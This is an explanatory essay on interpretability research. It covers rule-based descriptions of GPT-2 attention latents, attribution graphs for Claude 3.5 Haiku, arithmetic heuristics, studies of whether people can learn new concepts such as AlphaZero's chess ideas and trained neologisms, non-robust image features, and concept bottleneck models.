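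Absence rules can arise because tokens compete for attention. One latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small is active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" lowers the activation mainly by drawing attention away from "://". Suppose a token with value 1 has an attention score of 2, and the only other token has value 0 and a score of 3. The first token's weight is e²/(e² + e³) = 0.27, so the latent's activation is 0.27, whereas it would be 1 without the second token. Another copy of that second token lowers the activation to 0.16, so the same competition can also produce counting.

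A list of skip-gram rules can't express either behaviour exactly. Adding an earlier word can make such a rule fire but can't stop it from firing, so the list can't express "unless 'twitter' appears". Another first-layer latent tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times. The atom "'games' occurs earlier" has the same value for one occurrence as for five, so a latent that switched on only at the third occurrence would be a grade 4 feature over skip-gram atoms. It would be grade 1 if the atoms included one that counted occurrences.

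### A hundred rules for one latent

Friedman and colleagues tested skip-gram rules on 100 output latents from each head of GPT-2 small. The input SAE had 24,576 latents, which gives about 604 million possible key-query pairs. For each output latent, they kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and the 100 highest-scoring queries for each key. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how sensitive the output latent was to each pair on a small training set. The rules predicted that the latent was active if any of the chosen pairs matched.

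The test used the 100 text openings that activated the latent most and 100 random ones that left it inactive, with half of them held out for evaluation. (The appendix gives 150 of each and a three-way split.) *Recall* is the share of active cases that the rules catch, *precision* is the share of their "active" predictions that are right, and the *F1 score* combines the two and is high only when both are high. Predictions improved as the number of pairs grew. Ranking by sensitivity achieved higher recall with fewer pairs, but lower precision. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the latents well. Later layers had lower F1 scores and needed more rules, possibly because of faults in the SAEs.

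Some latents need far fewer rules. The single pattern "If … then" explains most of one latent's activity. A latent for cars needs a longer list that combines words such as "vehicle" and "truck" with words such as "sober" and "cruise", but the list is easy to understand because the rules don't interact.

A hundred rules with two atoms each have a size of 200, which is manageable for one latent. But the SAEs had 2,048 latents for each of the model's 144 heads, so describing them all at that size would take about 59 million atom occurrences, while the attention layers have only about 28 million weights. The description would also have to define the input latents. These correspond to single tokens in the first layer, but in later layers they depend on everything the earlier layers have computed.

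The frequency of absence rules is less clear. Friedman and colleagues report them for over a fourth of first-layer features in the abstract and for over a third of first-layer skip-gram features in the introduction. Both figures could be right, since they seem to be shares of different totals. The results section reports absence rules for the majority of skip-gram features, probably across all layers together, since a chart in the appendix shows that the rules become more common in higher layers. The criterion is also loose. For the best pair of each output latent, it requires only that some other input latent, the distractor, attract more attention and have a negative value score, even if the two input latents rarely occur together. In actual text, 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor. Those examples had lower activations on average, and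 each inserted copy of the distracting word, up to four, lowered the activation further.

The precision figures are probably too high, because half the test cases are active. Suppose the rules catch 90% of active cases and wrongly flag 2% of inactive ones. In a balanced test, their precision is 98%. In ordinary text, where the latent might be active on one token in a thousand, they would catch 90 active cases per 100,000 tokens and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so their precision would be 4%. The inactive test cases are also chosen at random, so they rarely include near misses, such as a text with "If … then" on which the latent stays inactive.

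The test also covers only a small part of the model. It leaves out the SAEs' errors and the *MLP layers*, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Friedman and colleagues didn't run GPT-2 with the rules in place of its heads, so their results don't show how often the model would then predict the same next word.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to follow the computation of a whole model on one prompt. They replaced the MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so its latents describe a step in the computation. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents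 and failed to reproduce 11.5% of the MLP layers' output. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model, had 30 million latents and failed to reproduce 21.7%.

With the ten-million-latent transcoder in place, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of the test prompts. The prompts covered only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

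To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore added error terms for whatever the transcoder had missed on that prompt and froze the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction. An *attribution graph* then uses arrows to show how the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the error terms contribute to one another and to the answer. Each arrow's strength is the source's activation multiplied by a weight, and the arrows into a latent add up to its total input.

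For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to latents for saying D, A and G in the right places, and those lead to latents for saying "DAG". Suppressing the latents for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the latents for saying "DA", as the graph predicts.

Error terms have no incoming arrows, so an explanation stops wherever it reaches one. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two measures of how much of the explanation is lost this way. *Completeness* is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the answer. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that can be traced from the answer back to the prompt without meeting an error term. The best of the four transcoders compared averaged 0.90 for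 completeness and 0.62 for replacement over 100 prompts. The replacement score is lower because losses build up over the steps between the answer and the prompt.

The full graphs can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. Cutting the graph for another acronym from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 nodes lowered completeness to 0.58. Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group similar latents, which Ameisen and colleagues did by hand and *ADAG* (2026) does automatically.

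To test the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues changed individual latents and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in the corrected model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, meaning they pointed in similar directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

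### Why a graph is not a rule

A graph for one prompt is more like an entry in a lookup table than a general rule. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected model matches the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. The frozen attention weights are specific to it too. A rule made from the graph would have to include both in its conditions, and hardly any other prompt would meet them.

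Sometimes the error terms hide most of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

Graphs also leave out inactive latents, which can matter as much as active ones. In Haiku, latents for familiar people and facts suppress latents for being unable to answer. When the model answers a question about a famous person, it does so partly because the "can't answer" latents are off, but the graph doesn't show them unless a researcher adds them. A general rule would need an "unless" condition for these latents.

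Similar prompts may not use the same latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. A rule for saying "during" would have to list several narrower latents, and larger transcoders made the latents narrower still.

### Explaining where a head attends

Freezing attention can remove the most interesting part of the explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by expanding attention scores into pairs of query and key latents, much as Friedman and colleagues did, with added terms for biases and SAE errors.

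The heads that copied "Sally" responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents from the key side of these heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to change the prediction, perhaps because other heads compensate when one stops attending. If so, a ruleset that named only one head would wrongly predict the effect of switching that head off.

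Adding attention made the graphs more complicated, because at each layer between two latents, information can pass through any one of the heads or skip them all. With 12 heads per layer and five layers between the latents, that gives 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing an SAE at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one attention layer. But without transcoders, the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. The method also doesn't automatically identify the competing tokens that received less of a head's attention.

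One finding by Kamath and colleagues suggests a way to shorten rules about attention. Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attend more strongly when two properties match and others when they clash, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the model first recalls a banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question. The same heads appeared to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

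Describing this behaviour with pairs of latents requires a separate rule for each pair, such as bananas and yellow or grass and green. With a suitable predicate, one rule might be enough, such as "attend if the properties match". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for such predicates by splitting a head's query–key space into a few components. Attention is high when the query and the key align within a component, so a component for categories could replace the separate rules for each category.

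### Arithmetic by many heuristics

Arithmetic makes these questions easier to study because a short algorithm exists and researchers can test every input in a range. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which layers and heads affected the answer in Llama 3 8B, they replaced the activations of each with those from another sum. When they kept the parts that mattered and set everything else to its average over arithmetic prompts, the right answer's score retained 96% of its advantage. The model answered every test prompt correctly, so the figure doesn't show whether these parts also explain its mistakes.

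In the 16 later layers, 200 units per layer, or about 1.5% of the units, were enough to compute the answers. Many responded to simple patterns. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, for instance. Nikankin and colleagues listed several types of pattern and matched a unit to a type if the two overlapped by more than 60%. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each of the four operations. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

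To test this, they switched off all the units of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the sums that the type should affect, and by less on other sums. Several types support each answer, so removing one often doesn't change it. Switching off the units from several types that applied to the same sum lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of units from types that didn't apply.

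Yes/no rules that state only when each heuristic applies would miss many of the model's errors. On average, more heuristics matched the sums it got wrong than the sums it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. A ruleset therefore also needs to include the strength of each heuristic.

This makes the ruleset long but far shorter than a lookup table. A table would need about 500,000 entries to cover every pair of whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000, while Nikankin and colleagues describe addition with about 3,200 units. The schoolbook method is much shorter than either. In Pythia, the heuristics were already the main mechanism at the earliest stage of training the team examined, and the final set formed gradually, with no sign of a late change like grokking.

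Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics in Haiku, connected in a graph. For 36 + 59, some latents represent a sum near 92 and others a sum ending in 5, which together give 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a final digit of 6, Haiku answered 98, which is wrong only in the ones digit. The last digit needs only 100 rules, one for each pair of final digits, whereas a table of all sums of numbers up to 99 has 10,000 entries.

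Some of these intermediate rules may be unavoidable for a network of this design. Suppose a latent adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active when the total is above zero. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums contain the same four numbers and therefore have the same total input. So a latent that is active only for sums of 5 can't be computed directly from the two numbers. The network needs an intermediate step, which Haiku's latents for particular pairs of digits seem to provide.

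### Rules that hold for every prompt

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for general rules in the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. The weight between two latents measures how strongly one would directly affect the other. But with millions of latents, many large weights connect latents that never occur together. A rule based on such a weight would be true but useless, because its condition would never arise. For example, many of the strongest connections for a latent that predicts names of games seemed unrelated to games.

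They reduced this problem by multiplying the weight V between a source latent s and a target latent t by a measure of how often they are active together:

V · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t],

where a is a latent's activation and E an average over many texts. More of the remaining connections made sense. However, the result now depends on the texts, and it drops exactly the kind of condition that absence rules need. If s always switches t off, they are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero.

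The method worked better when restricted to latents involved in addition. Most connections then fitted the arithmetic. For example, latents for the digit pairs 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both led to latents for numbers ending in 5. In the 18-layer model, the map of these connections contains 2,931 latents for 10,000 possible sums, so even a general account of one narrow task is long if every latent needs its own entry.

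More recent work also reads general information from weights. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes WeightLens, a tool that infers what a latent means from the weights alone, regardless of context. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses a cross-layer transcoder to read input-independent connections between concepts, but in models that process images. Neither method yet produces a set of rules that predicts the whole model's answers.

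### Wrong atoms or many parts?

A ruleset may be long either because researchers chose the wrong atoms for a compact computation, as with flat rules for parity, or because the network's computation consists of many separate parts.

Changing the atoms can shorten the description of the same network, which is some evidence for the first explanation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced it to latents in the first layer. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this hid a possible mechanism in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers, so the shorter account may be less faithful. Researchers disagree about which atoms work best. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a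 few ordinary units are enough to describe a circuit, while Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder latents did better than units on all their measures.

Changing the network can also shorten the description, which supports the second explanation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer tokens. Explaining 90% of the effect of attention then took, on average across ten attribution graphs, 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. The comparison used the same type of transcoder for both models, so the original GPT-2 probably used more parts than these tasks require.

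Both explanations remain possible for arithmetic. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a few circular features, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, preserve much of a model's accuracy. Thousands of heuristics might then be different descriptions of the same few waves, as in modular addition. But some important latents in Haiku, such as those for numbers that start with 95, don't fit this description. Nikankin and colleagues also regard waves as only part of the mechanism. They caution, however, that they chose the types of heuristic themselves and so may have imposed human categories on the model.

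An experiment on addition could help decide between the two. Researchers could replace the 3,200 important units with formulas from one short template, such as a few waves and a range of sizes, and then add individual descriptions for the units that fit worst. At each stage, they would measure how long the description is and how closely it matches the original model on all sums, including the model's wrong answers and the effects of swapping internal values. If the template alone matched the model closely, the long list of heuristics would have resulted from choosing the wrong atoms. If the match improved only as researchers added hundreds of individual descriptions, that would suggest a computation with many parts.

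A poor result could also mean that researchers had tried the wrong template. They would therefore need to run the same search on two networks built for comparison, one with a short algorithm hidden in a mixture of units and one with a long list of arbitrary exceptions. If the search couldn't find the hidden algorithm in the first, its failure on a language model would be little evidence that the model has no short rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest improving the search by learning the input latents together with the rules and rewarding shorter rules. The reward would also have to depend on the length of the latents' definitions.

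## Studies with people: whether new predicates can be learned and used

A ruleset with invented predicates can be thousands of times shorter than one without them, but that helps readers only if they can learn what the predicates mean. Even a short definition takes effort to use, and some of a network's features may have no readable definition, so people would have to learn them from examples.

### The cost of a new definition

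In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much effort people need to use short definitions. They recruited 900 people online and showed them rules about which meals or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule allowed dairy or vegetables if it was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm. Participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked a given one, or said whether changing one observation would change the verdict.

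Separate experiments varied three properties of the rules:

- their length, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 items in each conclusion;
- the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), which were combinations of conditions that either had a name and a definition or appeared in full wherever a rule needed them;
- repetition, with each condition appearing 2 to 5 times.

The analysis covered 367 people. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

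| Change | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more repetition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

New concepts slowed readers most, while the small effect of repetition could be due to chance. The effects of length were statistically significant for only one of the two topics. That topic was meals according to the paper's text, but its results table suggests it was medicines. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

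By these figures, one new concept adds as much time as five or six extra lines. But the comparison is not quite fair, because participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer, while they could skip most of the extra lines. Some of the added time may come from extra reasoning steps and not from the concept being new.

Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, but each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so a name saved little text and readers had to look up its definition. A predicate that replaces thousands of rules saves far more reading. The running-parity ruleset has 18 invented predicates, and even spending a minute on each would take far less time than reading 524,288 flat rules.

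*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) reports a forerunner of the study, with the same three factors. New concepts again increased response times more than length did, and naming the concepts again made people slower. This isn't an independent replication. Both studies also measured only the first encounter with a concept, since every question was about a different alien, and practice might reduce the slowdown. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and co-authors in which invented predicates sometimes helped people work out a program's answer faster, provided they could recognise what the predicates meant.

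### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

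They started with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means that the stronger would score about 61% in a match between them. In each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the activations of one layer such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

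where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the inferior line. The projection onto v then measures something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that satisfied all the constraints, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. (As printed, the formula also allows a v made up entirely of zeros, so the actual search presumably required some minimum difference.)

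Many such directions fit only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues collected *prototypes*, other positions where the same v separates the preferred line from an inferior one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This filter for teachability removed 97.6% of the concepts.

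A novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter compared the error in rebuilding v from the main directions in the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games with the error from the main directions on grandmasters' games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions used.

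The novelty filter therefore compares games rather than people's knowledge, and grandmasters might understand an idea that they seldom get to play. The teachability results also leave some doubt about how specific the concepts are. Training on a concept's prototypes also improved the earlier version's play on random positions, and by more than training on random positions did, so some prototypes may simply be instructive chess positions.

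### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all of whom have won world championship titles. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and afterwards solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

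| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The player solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterward, and called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural".

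All four players improved, but the evidence is weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With whole-number gains, these results imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still significant if the concepts are independent. A cruder test that counts only the eight rises and two falls gives an 11% probability of a split this uneven by chance.

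It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think this is less likely for players who already do so routinely. They used random positions as a comparison to address this problem when they trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions instead of prototypes. The players were also not told which puzzles shared a concept, so they would have had to work out the grouping themselves. Schut and colleagues say that what their two printed examples have in common may not be immediately clear.

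A better test would teach a player one concept, then give puzzles on that concept and on another the player hadn't studied. If the player improved equally on both, they probably learned AlphaZero's style rather than the concept. Players should also sort positions, including near misses, by whether the concept applies, because using a rule requires knowing whether its predicates hold. Finding the right move doesn't test this, since a player could find it without recognising the concept, or recognise the concept and still miscalculate. The study had no sorting task. It shows that experts can get better at something by studying examples selected using a direction inside a network, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they learned that direction as a predicate.

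### Are existing words enough?

Chess players use words such as "fork" and "pin" to discuss a game briefly. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words of this kind, *neologisms*, to talk about AI systems. They assume that machines' concepts differ from people's. Even a feature that looks like "sentiment" probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways, and a new label would remind researchers to look for the differences. A good word is general enough to use often, specific enough to be informative, and able to combine with other words.

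One objection Hewitt and colleagues answer is that the differences between models and people will disappear as models grow, since larger models already handle more of what people can do. They reply that people still can't explain why a meaningless change to a prompt sometimes changes the response drastically, and that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap. This shows that convergence isn't inevitable, but not that the gap will grow, because a system can outperform people by calculating further with familiar concepts. Schut and colleagues list computing power as a separate source of superhuman ability.

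Another view is that existing words suffice if we allow longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may exist for any concept, but say it could be too cumbersome to use, as if we had to define "house" every time we mentioned one. This is convincing for concepts that come up often. But it weakens the claim in their title from "can't" to "can't briefly". Whether that weaker claim holds depends on how often the rules use the word. In the alien experiments, where each concept appeared twice, names made readers slower.

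The concession also depends on which words are allowed. It is too generous for grade 4 features if the words can describe only what people notice. Also allowing words for pixels and weights makes it nearly trivial, because someone could then write out the network's arithmetic in English.

Others hope for an exhaustive map of a model's circuits and what each one does. Hewitt and colleagues object that such maps don't scale to larger models, and that a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has not been enough to understand the worm. The attribution graphs, which had hundreds of nodes for a single prompt, support the first objection. The second is weaker, because a wiring diagram shows only which cells connect, while the proposed map would include the function of each feature. New words would still be useful with such a map, because its entries need names and a long map becomes usable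 when a few good predicates summarise it.

### Training a new word

Hewitt and colleagues also show how to add a word to a language model. The model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers called its *embedding*. They add one new word to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, E, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

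The training examples are prompts x that contain the word, each with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋. Training looks for

min over E of the average of L(x, y₊, y₋),

where the loss L is low when the model favours the preferred response. The word comes to stand for whatever difference between the responses E can capture. For a human concept, people choose which responses to prefer. For a machine's concept, the pairs come from the machine's own behaviour.

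To teach length, the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma, an openly available model from Google, never met the length requirement on the test prompts with "ensure", but met it much more often with the new word.

They trained a word for diversity on responses from a stronger model, which had seen its previous responses and had to give a different one. They then tested the word by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten guesses 69% of the time. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even with 100 guesses its chance was about 20%. With the word, its guesses varied more and it was much more likely to find the number.

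Both of those words teach a human concept to a model. To learn a concept from a model instead, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses and trained a new word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Responses then averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the request was for an "extremely [new word]" response, and 3.2 when it was for an "extremely not [new word]" one. However, Gemma tends strongly to give a score of 4, and the negative request could produce a refusal, which Gemma often scored lowest. Refusals alone might explain the difference, so we can learn little from it about what Gemma scores highly.

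### Descriptions that work on the model

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), by Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim, tests whether a model can explain its new words in English. The researchers asked models a set of questions about each word, such as what kinds of responses it describes, and had another model, Gemini, summarise the answers. Not every question produced useful information about every word, but the summary for a word trained on incorrect answers defined it as giving wrong answers.

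Individual answers were less consistent. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about the work, quotes two descriptions of a word of this kind. One describes a complete failure to understand the prompt, and the other describes truncated sentences, missing words or random characters. A person who read only the second would expect garbled text rather than a fluent wrong answer.

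In *plug-in evaluation*, the researchers test a description of a new word by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and checking whether the model behaves the same way. In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a seemingly wrong synonym for a word they had trained on one-sentence answers. When they asked for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma replied, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." This was closer to the new word's effect than Gemma's reply when asked for a single sentence. The word "lack" also made Gemini 2.5 Pro much terser.

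The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It passes plug-in evaluation, but a person who read "give a lack answer" in a rule would not know what to expect. To test whether people understand the description, a study would have to ask them to read it and then pick out the responses that the new word had produced. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* also reports that new words worked better than examples in the prompt for combining up to three concepts, which is again evidence of control.

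### Pointing, controlling and understanding

People can point to a concept using anything that picks it out, such as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, a set of prototypes or a new embedding. They can control a model with the concept if using it changes the output as intended. They understand the concept well enough to use it in a ruleset if they can tell whether it applies to a new input and predict what follows.

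Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding and control as closely linked, and count a new word as a success if it lets people communicate something useful to the model. But a word can give people control without understanding, as "lack" did. Schut and colleagues changed how an earlier version of AlphaZero played by training it on prototypes, although they say that their explanations may not capture the full depth of the concepts. The reverse is also possible, since a grandmaster may recognise AlphaZero's plan in a new position but has no means of changing the program.

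A ruleset could still contain a predicate that only a machine can evaluate. The reader would run a detector and look up the rule that applies, much as a doctor uses a blood test. But the detector's definition counts towards the ruleset's size. For a concept in layer 19 of AlphaZero, that definition includes a direction of up to 16,384 numbers and all the layers that compute the activations the detector uses.

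### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide the hardest case. A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier label a dog as a cat, and researchers call such altered images *adversarial examples*. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and co-authors argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often exploit patterns that do predict the label. They altered images so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer. The resulting training set looked full of errors to a person, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It must have learned from the patterns that people don't notice, which Ilyas and his co-authors called *non-robust features*.

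A pattern can be reliable even if people can't see it. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and each pixel varies at random by about 0.1. Each pixel also has a fixed sign, plus or minus. In pictures of cats, pixels with a plus are 0.01 brighter and pixels with a minus are 0.01 darker, and in pictures of dogs the shifts are reversed. No one would notice a shift ten times smaller than the noise. But if a network multiplies each pixel's deviation from its average by its sign and adds up the results, the total is about +100 for cats and −100 for dogs, with a typical error of only 10. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the right direction is enough to turn a typical cat total into a typical dog total, or the reverse.

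Over atoms that describe what people see, this feature is grade 4, because two images can look identical and still differ in it. It has an exact definition over pixels, but if the signs are arbitrary, that definition is a list of 10,000 entries. Researchers can point to the pattern, use it to control the network, and explain how the sum works, but they can't check for the feature by looking at a picture.

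The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such features are real patterns that science could investigate or only artefacts of how deep networks process data. The evidence is mixed. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed adversarial examples that carried no useful pattern for another network to learn, so the explanation by Ilyas and his co-authors does not cover all adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, from 2023, Ang Li and co-authors found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained by methods that don't use labels. This suggests that the features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, although a real pattern could also be hard for some methods to exploit.

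The answer would decide whether people should bother to learn the predicate. A pattern that comes from the animals themselves might teach biologists something, while one that comes from a particular camera would stop working with a different camera. The answer makes no difference to mechanism faithfulness. If the network uses the pattern, a ruleset that leaves it out will wrongly predict how the network responds when someone changes those pixels.

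## Models built so that their vocabulary is fixed or easy to find

The previous sections covered networks trained only for performance, whose vocabulary had to be found afterwards. Designers can instead restrict a network before or during training so that its atoms are known in advance or easy to identify. The restriction usually reduces accuracy or requires more computing power, and it may only move the mismatch to another part of the model.

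### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes. A court or hospital that uses an explained black box has to trust both the network and its explanation, and the two may disagree. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. For many datasets, a large number of models predict about equally well, and the larger that set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one.

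Her best example is predicting whether a person will be arrested again. A list of three rules does about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts have used. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules contain five conditions in total.

Rudin's rule learner started with columns that people had already defined, such as "age" and "prior offences". A photograph has no such columns, and a short list of rules over single pixels is unlikely to be accurate. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored patches from training pictures, so that each decision is explained by statements like "this patch looks like that one". A reader can see both patches, but a neural network still computes the similarity, so this basic condition, or atom, has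 no readable definition. Her argument is strong when good atoms exist but offers much less guidance on what to do without them.

Where atoms exist, nested k-DNFs are an alternative to decision trees and short rule lists. Cooper and colleagues designed these rulesets so that every "yes" and every "no" has a sufficient reason of at most k atoms. A nested k-DNF arranges up to k² atoms in a grid with k rows. Each rule takes atoms from the left end of one or more rows, with at most k in total. For k = 3, that allows at most ten non-redundant rules over nine atoms. In their experiments, these rulesets were competitive with decision trees.

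### Deciding through a fixed list of concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* works in two steps. A network turns the input into scores for a fixed list of named concepts, and a second model computes the decision from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and co-authors introduced the name in 2020. A person can look at the scores, correct one that is wrong and see how the decision changes.

A common test is CUB-200, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as "the bill is black". The second step is often a neural network too. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) uses a typical one with about 60,000 parameters as its baseline. A fixed vocabulary doesn't make those parameters readable.

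*Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Pietro Barbiero and co-authors, 2022) describes a way to read rules from this step. Training pushes the model to rely on only a few concepts for each class. For every example the model assigns to a class, the method records which of those concepts score above 0.5, then joins the resulting combinations with "or" and simplifies them. A model that recognises robins might rely only on the breast and the feet, which would give the rule "if the breast is red and the feet are not webbed, the bird is a robin".

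### Leakage

The cut-off at 0.5 discards information that the model may be using. Suppose species A and B both have red wings and species C doesn't. Only A has a long tail, but tails aren't on the list of concepts. If both steps train together, the network can learn to score "the wing is red" at 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.05 for C. The second step can then identify every species correctly by predicting A when the score is above 0.9, C when it is below 0.5 and B when it is in between. Researchers call this *leakage*, because information about the tail has leaked into the score for the wing.

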